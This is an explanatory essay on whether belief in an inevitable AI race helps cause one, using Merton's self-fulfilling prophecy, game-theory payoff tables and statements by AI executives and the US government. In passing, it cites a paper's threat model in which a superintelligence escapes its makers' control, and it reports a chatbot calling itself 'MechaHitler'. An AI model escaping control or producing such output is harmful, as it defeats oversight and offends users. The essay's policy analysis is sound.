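# Does believing an AI race is inevitable help to cause it?

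## What does it mean for a belief to make itself true?

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that comes true only because people act on it. Sociologists have studied such beliefs since the 1940s, in bank panics, schoolrooms and quarrels between states, and some writers now suspect that the AI industry is acting on one. Many people who build or regulate AI think that advanced AI, roughly a system that can match or surpass people across most kinds of mental work, will arrive whatever any one company or country does. Suppose every developer thinks so and expects the others to build it. Each then builds as fast as it can for fear of falling behind, and they all turn out to be right about one another. But they never learn whether the others would have built it if everyone had expected restraint.

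In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people argue about the technology's future, Fisher and Severini (2025) conclude that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, a common name for advanced AI) does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. They trace this idea to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, who argued in 1993 that the prize was so large that people would stop at nothing to get there first. In a race of this kind, developers or states go faster, giving up some safety, because they expect their rivals to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a narrower point, mainly about states. They deny that any rival is certain to race no matter what happens, and warn that a state that races on that assumption may push its rival into starting. Both papers argue from incentives,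 and neither takes on the hard part of the question, which is measuring how developers would behave if they believed something else.

### The run on the Last National Bank

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), explained the idea with an invented bank. In 1932, the Last National Bank is financially sound. One Wednesday its president notices local factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows, though payday is not until Saturday. They have heard that the bank cannot pay its debts. The rumour is false, but no bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so every withdrawal brings the rumour closer to being true and gives the people still in line more reason to stay. By the end of the next day the bank has failed.

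Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in ways that make it come true. He called the result a "reign of error", because the prophet can point to the course of events as proof of having been right. In one of his examples, which is closer to an AI race, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's moves with "defensive" moves of its own, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about.

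A belief is self-fulfilling only if the outcome was open to begin with, the belief changed what people did, and their actions produced the outcome. If a bank was already insolvent, depositors who feared it would fail were right, but their fear did not make it insolvent. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a research review, Biggs (2011) doubts that belief changed what people did in one of Merton's own cases. Merton held that white Americans denied Black pupils decent schools because they thought the pupils inferior, and that the pupils then did worse because of their poor schooling. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of an excuse for hatred and fear, in which case changing it would not have been enough to get the schools funded. An AI company that blames its speed on its rivals could also be making an excuse, if it would build just as fast for the profit. Or a company might really speed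 up out of fear of a rival that was already speeding up for its own reasons. In that case, the belief changed what the company did but did not cause the rival's effort.

Merton required the belief to be false at the start. Biggs loosens this to "false or arbitrary", to include cases where there was no fact to be wrong about. When police charge an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" violent beforehand, but easier to ask whether it would have gone home quietly if the police had held off. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether a government is "really" a racer beyond what it would do if others raced and what it would do if they held back.

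Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the process and think their belief merely reflected the facts. Driving on the left in Britain doesn't meet this condition, because every driver knows that the others keep left only because everyone does. The condition seems too strict for AI. A depositor who fully understands bank runs may still join one. Developers may likewise race even if they know that mutual fear drives the race, and their expectations would still have caused it.

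Most correct predictions do not bring about what they predict. Astronomers who forecast the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit, to use Merton's example, and a patient who expects relief from morphine gets much of it from the drug itself. Other predictions defeat themselves, and Merton called these suicidal prophecies. If enough drivers hear that the roads will be jammed on Friday and leave on Thursday instead, Friday's roads are clear. A forecast of a reckless AI race could fulfill or defeat itself, since one government might respond by speeding up and another by asking for a treaty. Anyone arguing that belief in a race helped cause it therefore has to show that the belief pushed people toward racing, not just that it influenced them.

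### Eventually, soon, and regardless of us

People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean that someone will build it eventually, that someone will build it soon, or that rivals will build it regardless of what the speaker's own company or country does.

*On Inevitability* (2026) criticizes the move from saying AGI will come "eventually" to saying it will come "soon". Almost anything will happen over a long enough future, so the "eventually" claim is easy to make and gives no reason to build anything today. The essay compares this move to arguing that since death comes some day, it may as well come now. It proposes that anyone who thinks AGI is inevitable should say whether it is "5-inevitable", meaning bound to come within five years, or something slower. It then denies that AI is inevitable even on such a timescale, because very few companies can advance the technology and they must spend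 hundreds of billions of dollars to do it. This is a good reason to think somebody could stop them, but a weaker reason to think anybody will.

A different mistake is to infer that because someone will build advanced AI eventually, it will be built whatever we do. Suppose that only two companies in the world can build it. Alder plans to do so in twenty years, when it expects to know how to do it safely. Birch wants to build it only if Alder does. Someone will build advanced AI eventually, because Alder will, but if Alder dropped its plan, Birch would stay out. Now suppose Alder's directors hear that AI is inevitable and take this to mean that Birch is about to overtake them. They start at once, Birch sees this and follows, and advanced AI arrives in five years instead of twenty.

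Alder's directors believed that Birch would build advanced AI soon regardless of what Alder did. Birch did build it soon, but only because Alder did, so the "regardless" part of the belief was false. The directors will never learn this, because they never tried holding back, and they can go on believing they had no choice. The "regardless" part could still become true later, because once Birch has bought its data centres and hired its staff, it may carry on even if Alder stops.

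So a self-fulfilling account mainly explains timing. It can explain how the belief that rivals will build such machines regardless leads everyone to build them soon, but it explains little about whether anyone ever will. If the machines are possible and useful, that depends only slightly on today's opinions and much more on physics, long-run costs and whether every later generation keeps up whatever restraint this one agrees to.

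The "soon" claim can also fulfil itself without a rival. Investors who expect advanced AI within a few years pay for the computers and researchers that bring it nearer. Biggs describes a fraudulent version of this loop, Charles Ponzi's 1920 scheme in Boston. Ponzi paid early investors with later investors' money, each payout made the scheme more believable, and the number of investors grew from seventeen in January to about twenty thousand in July. The scheme had no productive business behind it and collapsed. Money spent on AI buys working machines, so a prophecy that investors fulfil this way could last. But it would depend on investors' enthusiasm, which a treaty between rivals would not change.

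### Some words from game theory

Some terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, make the question more precise. The definitions here follow *Game Theory*, an introductory article (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003). A payoff is a number that ranks how good an outcome is for an actor, and it can reflect profit, safety, national pride or anything else the actor cares about. An actor's best choice, or best response, is the one with the highest payoff given what the others do. In practice an actor has to go by what it expects the others to do, so its choice depends on its beliefs about them.

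An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each actor, in which no actor would gain by changing only their own choice. A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for an actor whatever the others do. If racing is dominant for every developer, then the belief that rivals will race doesn't affect whether developers race, since each would race even if it were sure that the others would not.

A game can have more than one equilibrium, and Turocy and von Stengel give an example in which a single contract clause creates a second one. An internet company chooses between good and bad service, and a customer chooses whether to sign a contract. At first, bad service pays the company better whatever the customer does. The customer foresees this and does not sign, which is the only equilibrium. Then a clause is added that lets the customer cancel. Bad service no longer earns the company more from a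 customer who signs, so there are now two equilibria, good service with a contract and bad service without one. Both sides prefer the first. Yet if each expects the worst of the other, the company provides bad service and the customer does not sign. Neither can do better by changing its choice alone, so both expectations turn out to be correct.

Writers disagree about what kind of game AI competition is. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that, under conditions it assumes AI development meets, the only equilibrium in a single round of play is for everyone to accelerate, even though everyone would do better under coordinated restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models a contest between states for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a "trust dilemma", in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe that others will. The claim that a race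 is inevitable could therefore determine whether states race in the second model, whereas in the first it correctly describes the equilibrium.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student knows that the instructor will be late but thinks nobody else does. When one student says so aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, though nobody has learned anything new about the instructor. Developers could be like the students before anyone speaks, each privately willing to slow down but thinking it is the only one.

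### What would count as evidence

The cleanest test of whether a belief makes itself true is to change only the belief. Experimenters have done this in schools by telling teachers that certain pupils, whom the experimenters had picked at random, showed unusual promise. Biggs reports that under the most favourable conditions those pupils later scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on IQ tests than the others, enough to put 63% of them above the other group's median. Nobody can assign beliefs at random to AI companies or governments, so the evidence about them has to come from less controlled comparisons.

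The self-fulfilling account would gain support if developers slowed down after learning that a feared rival was not racing, while the potential profits stayed the same. Past races in which the two sides had misjudged each other, as their records later revealed, would also support it. So would evidence that people believed in the race before it began. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, citing low government investment in frontier systems, researchers who still moved between laboratories and countries, and the many leading models that anyone could download. If they were right, people who already spoke of an unavoidable race were not describing one that existed. But their evidence bears more on states than on companies, and companies were already competing hard.

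What people say about their reasons is weaker evidence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes Senator Richard Blumenthal setting aside calls to pause AI development with the words "I don't think it's going to happen." The study interprets this as the belief in inevitability shaping what senators think they can do. That may be right, but a senator could also doubt that a pause will happen because too few colleagues would vote for it, and we can't tell from the remark whether a more hopeful senator would have got any further.

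Evidence that developers go just as fast when they feel sure of their lead, or that rivals' programmes began early and never responded to anyone else's restraint, would count against the account. The history of bank runs is a reason for caution. Runs in the United States did force some sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, but Biggs found scant evidence that they often made solvent banks fail. In the 1930s, and even in the Chicago panic of 1932, on which Merton based his parable, the banks that failed were mostly weaker than the survivors before the runs began. Solvent banks could survive because their large depositors, who were better informed, did not panic. Economic historians could work this out because they had the banks' financial records from before the panic. The equivalent for AI would be a measure of how much each developer wanted to build before it began to worry about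 the others.

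## Who says advanced AI is inevitable, and what do they use the claim for?

In 2015, Sam Altman used the claim that AI is inevitable to argue for a new AI project. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces his exchange with Elon Musk, which became public because Musk sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT that Altman now runs. On May 25, before Musk helped found OpenAI later that year, Altman wrote to him that he had been wondering whether anyone could keep people from building AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with many of the top fifty or so researchers, a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world, and start-up pay for the people who built it. Musk replied that night that it was "probably worth a conversation".

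Altman's email starts from the "eventually" version of the claim, that nobody can permanently stop humanity from building advanced AI, and concludes that the newcomer must hurry to get there before Google. That conclusion also assumes that Google would press on whatever anyone else did. Altman gave no argument for this, and Musk, who received the email, may not have needed one. Musk testified in 2026 that OpenAI grew out of a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", apparently for siding with his own species against machines (Fortune, 2026).

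### Better us than them

Any group that trusts itself more than it trusts the current leaders can use the email's argument, including people inside a laboratory that began with it.

By September 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over who would control a new for-profit company. Two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, who led Google's DeepMind lab, could create one. But they told Musk that the structure he wanted would let him become a dictator too if he chose. Musk broke off the talks that day and left OpenAI's board the following year.

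In July 2023 Elon Musk launched xAI, a competitor to OpenAI. He said that day that he would "press pause" on advanced AI if he could, but "It doesn't seem like that is realistic", so he would try to "grow an AI in a good way" (NBC San Diego, *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*). Two days later he called xAI "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). In the same conversation where he said a pause seemed unrealistic, he told two members of Congress that he thought China's government would be open to working on an international framework for AI. One of them, Mike Gallagher, doubted that this would slow China down. If Musk was right about China, a pause was more realistic than he suggested, and few people were better placed to argue for one.

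In 2021, between these two foundings, Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. About five years later, Amodei wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, others "will do so nearly as fast". That fits the pattern, but a statement made so long after the founding is weak evidence of why the group left.

OpenAI is the clearest case of the belief producing a competitor, because Altman stated the belief before he had an AI company to defend. With xAI, it's harder to separate the belief from a personal feud and a large market. A new entrant doesn't by itself show that the incumbents sped up. Google already owned DeepMind in 2015 and had its own reasons to keep going. But the foundings do show that the argument "someone will build it, so better us" can increase the number of builders, since each new laboratory is one more rival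 for the next group of doubters to distrust.

The same rivalry shaped how OpenAI raised money. Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI, Musk told them by email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment. OpenAI says he eventually donated less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. By early 2017 the founders had worked out that they would need billions of dollars. Altman testified in 2026 that becoming a for-profit was the only way to raise enough, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The wish to reach AGI before Google, which had been a reason to start the nonprofit, therefore became a reason to stop relying on it once the founders knew the cost.

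### Amodei's two passages

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a company that warns about AI more than most, makes the fullest recent statement of the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay published in January 2026. The essay describes the dangers of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Near the end, Amodei considers slowing down as a remedy but rejects it, writing that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology" is "fundamentally untenable".

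Amodei argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from data and computing power, and that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". If one company held back, he says, others would take its place. If every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He does not see how anyone could persuade them to stop, because the technology has enormous economic and military value and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a deal.

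The point about the transistor supports only the claim that powerful AI will arrive "eventually". It is compatible with arrival in 2027 or in 2080, and it doesn't show that rivals would build it "nearly as fast". His argument therefore depends on his claims about companies and autocracies, which concern what particular people would do now.

Near the start of the same essay, Amodei warns against "doomerism", by which he means, among other things, believing that doom is inevitable, "which is both a false and self-fulfilling belief". This doesn't strictly contradict his later claim that the technology is inevitable, because he thinks its outcome is still open.

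Harlan Stewart works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, he suggested why belief in doom would be self-fulfilling: people who hear that nothing can be done will do nothing. He added that his own camp does not think nothing can be done. He put the chance of catastrophe at about 75%, and said that if he thought it inevitable he would "just be relaxing".

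If Stewart has the mechanism right, it also applies to slowing down. People who are sure that no slowdown can work won't spend years designing inspections or drafting a treaty. One of Amodei's two reasons for thinking autocracies can't be stopped is that no enforcement mechanism exists, but whether one is ever built depends partly on whether people think it's worth building. His other reason, the value of the prize, doesn't depend on anyone's attitude. The two passages are therefore consistent if the prize alone would keep autocracies racing, even under a deal that inspectors could check. If it wouldn't, Amodei's claim that autocracies can't be stopped is itself a self-fulfilling belief of the kind he warned his readers against.

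The rest of the essay is less fatalistic than its strongest sentence. Amodei wants the United States to deny autocracies advanced chips and the machines for making them, which he thinks would slow those countries by a few years. Democracies could then use some of that lead to build more carefully, under laws that bind all their companies. He also sees "a decent chance" that much more significant action will one day be justified, given stronger evidence of danger. It is unclear what that action could be if even a substantial slowdown is untenable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei had not even discussed building the capacity to slow down if necessary. He suspected Amodei felt unable to raise the subject in public.

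### From superintelligence to state law

OpenAI's leaders had made a more careful version of the argument three years earlier. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They argued that the benefits were huge, the cost of building it fell each year, and the number of builders was growing quickly, so stopping it would take something like global surveillance, and even that might fail. They concluded that "we have to get it right".

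But OpenAI's leaders were writing about stopping superintelligence, and they were open to slowing it. The same text proposes that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year, backed by an international inspectorate modelled on the one for nuclear energy. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders apparently thought superintelligence was nearly impossible to prevent but quite possible to delay, which is a consistent position.

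By March 2025 the company's emphasis had changed. When the Trump administration asked for suggestions for a national AI plan, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, answered that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though he judged it no better than several American models.

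Lehane uses that race to justify nearly every request in the submission. He noted that American states had introduced 781 AI-related bills that year and argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China. He asked the federal government to shield companies that joined a voluntary scheme from state rules on the most advanced models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. On copyright, he wrote that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies lost the protection of "fair use", then "the race for AI is effectively over". Authors and publishers were suing OpenAI at the time over whether fair use covered such training. He also wanted public support for data centres, including tax credits, loans and government commitments to buy computing power. Without fast action, he warned, global investment would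 flow to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party.

Some of these requests may be good policy. Fifty sets of state rules would be a nuisance to any company, whatever China does. But ten years earlier, Altman had told Musk that their laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation". Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows that even then, a month after his first email, Altman proposed holding back a public letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way. He expected more people to be willing to back it by then, and Musk agreed. Because they believed AI was coming anyway, they put building it ahead of asking for limits on it.

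The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". It opens with a statement by President Trump that, as "our global competitors race to exploit these technologies", the United States must secure "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction, which Asia Times quotes, compares the contest to the space race and calls it imperative that America and its allies win. The plan lists more than ninety federal actions to that end. Technology executives praised it. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) gives the most prominent place to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the competitors in the race. Huang called Trump an advantage that no other country could have.

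The Trump administration already wanted to dominate AI before OpenAI sent its submission, so OpenAI's lobbying can't fully explain why the government embraced a race. Trump had signed an order in January 2025 that made "global dominance" in AI official policy, and Lehane quoted it at the top of his submission. OpenAI was basing its requests on what the administration already believed.

OpenAI and Amodei both think that China's progress can be influenced. Lehane, like Amodei, asked the government to keep advanced chips from China, and both men think that this would slow their Chinese rivals. They consider those rivals unstoppable only in the sense that neither an agreement nor setting an example would stop them. The two call this a fact about technology, but it is largely a judgement about trust, because they doubt that Beijing would keep a promise or that anyone could catch it cheating.

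### The missing builders

In 2018 two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, published *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, one of the first studies of talk about an AI race. They distinguished the danger of such talk from the dangers of running a race and of somebody winning it. They argued that talk alone could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder, even if nobody was yet racing in earnest. They suggested describing AI as a shared project, but the industry and the White House described it as a race. This is consistent with the talk having fed the race, but also with Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh having noticed the early signs of a race that was coming regardless.

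Claims that advanced AI is inevitable tend to leave out the people building it. Altman wrote in 2015 of something that was "going to happen anyway". OpenAI's leaders called superintelligence "inherently part of the technological path we are on". Amodei writes that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", without mentioning at that point that his company is one of those providing it. Reworded to name the companies, his sentence would be "Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few others are about to hand humanity almost unimaginable power", which invites the reader to ask whether they might choose not to. Fisher and Severini included the builders when they traced inevitability to what powerful competitors believe.

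The rival who supposedly can't be stopped has also changed. In 2015 it was Google. By 2025 it was the Chinese Communist Party, and in Amodei's essay it is authoritarian countries in general, and also other companies. The recommendation to build stayed the same each time. A critic will conclude that people wanted to build and looked for a rival to justify it. A more charitable reading is that the rival changed because the world did. In 2015 no Chinese laboratory was close to the frontier, but ten years later DeepSeek was. Both readings could be true, and the emails aren't enough to settle the question.

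### Do they mean it?

Critics say that the claim is convenient for the people who make it. Quartz described Amodei's essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Believing that AI is unstoppable lets people who run AI companies avoid the hard question of whether they should. There is some evidence, however, that the speakers believe what they say.

The best evidence that these people believe what they say comes from private emails. In 2015, when Altman had no AI company whose conduct he needed to excuse, he told Musk much the same thing he told the public in 2023. But he was pitching to a rich man who already distrusted Google, so he may have written what Musk wanted to hear. The 2017 email is harder to dismiss, because Brockman and Sutskever risked losing the project's main funder to make their point about dictatorship. They also admitted that they had let "the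 idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and they asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" People who were only pretending to fear AGI would have had little reason to write such an email, but it also shows that the same people were motivated by both money and fear.

Amodei reports that he and Anthropic's other co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That weakens the suspicion that they are motivated by money, but not that they enjoy the influence. He also says that Anthropic kept arguing for regulation against government policy, though many people advised against it because they expected the company to suffer, and that its valuation rose more than sixfold in the meantime. He offers this as evidence that a company can speak its mind and still prosper. But a stance is the strongest evidence of sincerity when it harms the person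 who takes it, and by his own account this one had not harmed Anthropic much.

Stewart's criticism, which Mowshowitz reprints, is more pointed. In 2023 Anthropic held that developers should assume AI might be very hard to make safe until they had enough evidence that it wasn't. In his essay, Amodei asks for stronger evidence of danger before drastic action. This shifts the burden of proof in a direction that suits a company with products to sell. Amodei could reply that a company can hold itself to a strict standard without wanting governments to impose one on everybody. That distinction is fair, but it is also convenient for a company under commercial pressure.

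Musk's motives are the least clear. He told a jury in 2026 that AI "could kill us all". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that he presented himself as a champion of safety against a company consumed by profit. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had really cared about winning the race with Google, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Both sides were trying to win a lawsuit. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so the verdict did not settle the question of anyone's motives.

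A remark Musk made outside court may be more revealing. Presenting xAI's new model in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, noted that xAI's chatbot had spent part of that week praising itself as "MechaHitler", and judged that Musk had put speed ahead of safety. Someone who would build AI out of curiosity might carry on even if every competitor stopped, so the belief that others will build it anyway would comfort him more than it would motivate him.

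Most of these people probably believe the claim, and it also suits them. Someone who already wants to build AI has little incentive to look for flaws in an argument that justifies building it. Sincerity doesn't settle whether the belief speeds anyone up. A sincere believer might have built just as fast without it, which was Biggs's worry about Merton's schools. The claim can also influence people who hear it, even if the speaker doesn't believe it. An official in Beijing who reads "Winning the Race" can't know whether it is sincere, and would take a considerable risk by assuming it was a bluff.

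## When can beliefs alone decide whether there is a race?

Whether that official in Beijing should worry about the slogan "Winning the Race" depends on what China would do if it were certain that the Americans were bluffing. If China would race anyway because it wants the technology for its own sake, the slogan changes nothing. If China would rather hold back for as long as America does, the slogan could be enough to make China race. A game with two players and two choices shows how this depends on the payoffs.

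### The tipping probability

Suppose now that Alder and Birch, the two companies that could build advanced AI, are equally matched, and each has to decide, without talking to the other, whether to race or hold back. Alder's payoff depends on both decisions. The labels below are the ones Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use.

| | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds back | N (neither races) | UN (Alder alone holds back) |
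| Alder races | UR (Alder alone races) | R (both race) |

Birch has the same four payoffs with the names swapped. Let q be the probability, in Alder's opinion, that Birch will race. Holding back then earns Alder (1 − q) × N + q × UN on average, and racing earns it (1 − q) × UR + q × R. Racing is the better bet if

q × (R − UN) > (1 − q) × (N − UR).

On the left is what Alder saves by racing if Birch turns out to race, multiplied by the chance that Birch does. On the right is what Alder throws away by racing if Birch would have held back, multiplied by the chance of that. The two sides are equal when q reaches

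q* = (N − UR) / ((N − UR) + (R − UN)).

The tipping probability is q*. Alder does better to race if it thinks the probability that Birch will race is above q*, and better to hold back if it thinks the probability is below q*. The formula applies when N is at least as large as UR and R is larger than UN, so that Alder never loses by doing the same as Birch.

If the payoffs N, UR, R and UN are 3, 4, 2 and 0, the formula doesn't apply, because UR is larger than N. If Birch holds back, Alder gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Birch races, Alder gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is dominant, meaning it is better for Alder whatever Birch does, so Alder's beliefs about what Birch will do make no difference to what Alder should do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which Alder and Birch both race and get 2 each, though they would each have got 3 if both had held back.

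With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Alder does best to hold back if Birch holds back (3 against 2) and to race if Birch races (1 against 0). The tipping probability is (3 − 2) / ((3 − 2) + (1 − 0)), or one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who must all work together to catch a stag but can each catch something smaller alone. Like the internet company's contract with a cancellation clause, it has two equilibria. With the same set of payoffs, Alder and Birch may both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

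A director who says that Birch will build advanced AI "regardless of us" is setting q at 1. In a stag hunt the tipping probability is always below 1, so racing is the better choice for this director, however much better mutual restraint would be. A director who thought only that Birch might well race would have to estimate q and compare it with the tipping probability.

Believing that a race is coming can also discourage people from joining it. Suppose a two-sided race is so dangerous that Alder would rather lose to Birch than take part, while racing alone is still better than mutual restraint. The payoffs could be 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 0 for a two-sided race and 1 for losing. In this game, which game theorists call chicken, Alder races only if it expects Birch to hold back. Convincing Alder that Birch is sure to race would then keep Alder out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum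 assume in their tables that R is larger than UN, but they leave open whether a state certain that its rival will race should race too, since human extinction could be much worse than losing.

### How to turn one game into the other

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma above, which they think reflects how advocates of racing see the situation. They then change one number at a time until it becomes a stag hunt.

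They begin with R, the payoff when both sides race, and cut it from 2 to 1 because a race would leave less time for safety research and raise the risk of nuclear war. Racing is still each side's better choice whatever the other does, since it yields 4 rather than 3 if the other side stays out and 1 rather than 0 if the other side races. In a prisoner's dilemma, then, showing that a race would be terrible for everyone gives neither side a reason to stay out, unless the race would be even worse for it than staying out alone.

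Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum next lower UR, the payoff for racing alone, from 4 to 3. Advocates of racing expect the winner to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would give the winner that much power. They also doubt that a large lead would last, because rivals could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres. Each side now gets 3 if it races alone or if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. Mutual restraint has become an equilibrium, since neither side would gain by leaving it. But racing does better than holding back if the rival races, and no worse if the rival doesn't, so the tipping probability is zero and the slightest doubt about the rival favours racing. They write that racing is "no longer the dominant strategy" here, which is strictly correct, but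 a cautious government would still race.

The paper's argument would be very weak without its next step, which raises N from 3 to 5 on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the dangers that remain when nobody races. The payoffs become 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the tipping probability rises to two thirds, so a state would hold back even if it thought its rival slightly more likely than not to race.

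Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for a stag hunt depends on the gains from cooperation, and two states may not get those gains merely by not racing. The benefits they list include shared safety research and enforceable agreements. Two governments that each held back, with no agreement and no inspectors, might get a payoff closer to 3 than to 5. In that case, states would need to already be cooperating before they had much reason to trust one another to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that this is why they want governments to start building cooperation, and that states can begin with easy forms that don't require much trust.

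They also warn readers not to rely much on anything about the numbers except their order. The order is enough to show that there are two equilibria and that beliefs can determine which one occurs, but not how much doubt it would take to end restraint. If the payoff from racing alone were 4.9 instead of 3, the order would be the same, but the tipping probability would be only 9%.

### The case for a trust dilemma

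In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from their opponents' assumptions and conclude that states face a stag hunt, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. Advocates of a race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, even a state that races alone is in great danger. Its rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished. A machine able to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, and democracy might not survive.

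This argument is clever because an advocate of racing who avoids its conclusion by playing down what superintelligence could do also gives up the main reason to race for it. But it applies only to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state can want a general lead in technology without racing for superintelligence, and they think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

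In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their argument requires that a state gets 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. The tipping probability is then 8/9, so a state would hold back unless it thought the chance of its rival racing was higher than that.

The same paper also describes an American government that is close to building superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. The government believes that if America holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers no better than losing control. Racing therefore carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% chance, so America races. The tipping probability in this example is 10%, so the government would have held back if it had put the chance of China building superintelligence at 5%.

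The tipping probabilities, 8/9 and 1/10, differ mainly because the two cases assume different payoffs for racing alone. In the table of payoffs, a lone racer gets a fifth of what it would get from mutual restraint. In the American example it gets nine tenths, because the example counts only the risk of losing control, not war or tyranny at home. Two people could therefore agree that the AI race is a trust dilemma but disagree about whether a government with ordinary suspicions should race.

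| Case | N | UR | R | UN | Tipping probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None, racing is dominant |
| The same with a more dangerous race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None, racing is dominant |
| The same with less to gain from racing alone | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| American example in *The Manhattan Trap* | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1/10 |
| Simple stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
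| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, with gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8/9 |

Katzke and Futerman argue that a promise to hold back works only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds what a state could gain by racing, and they doubt that any promise between states could carry so large a penalty when survival is at stake. Inspections leave the payoffs unchanged but change what each side believes about the other, which is enough in a trust dilemma. The inspections need not be perfect, because a state needs only enough confidence in the other's restraint to stay on the right side of its tipping probability. They add that inspections can be looser the wider the gap in payoff between mutual restraint and a mutual race. That is true only if the payoff for racing alone stays low. The formula compares the payoff for mutual restraint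 (N) with the payoff for racing alone (UR), so the prospect of a race that ruins both sides does little for trust if a lone racer would do nearly as well as under mutual restraint.

### The better outcome and the safer choice

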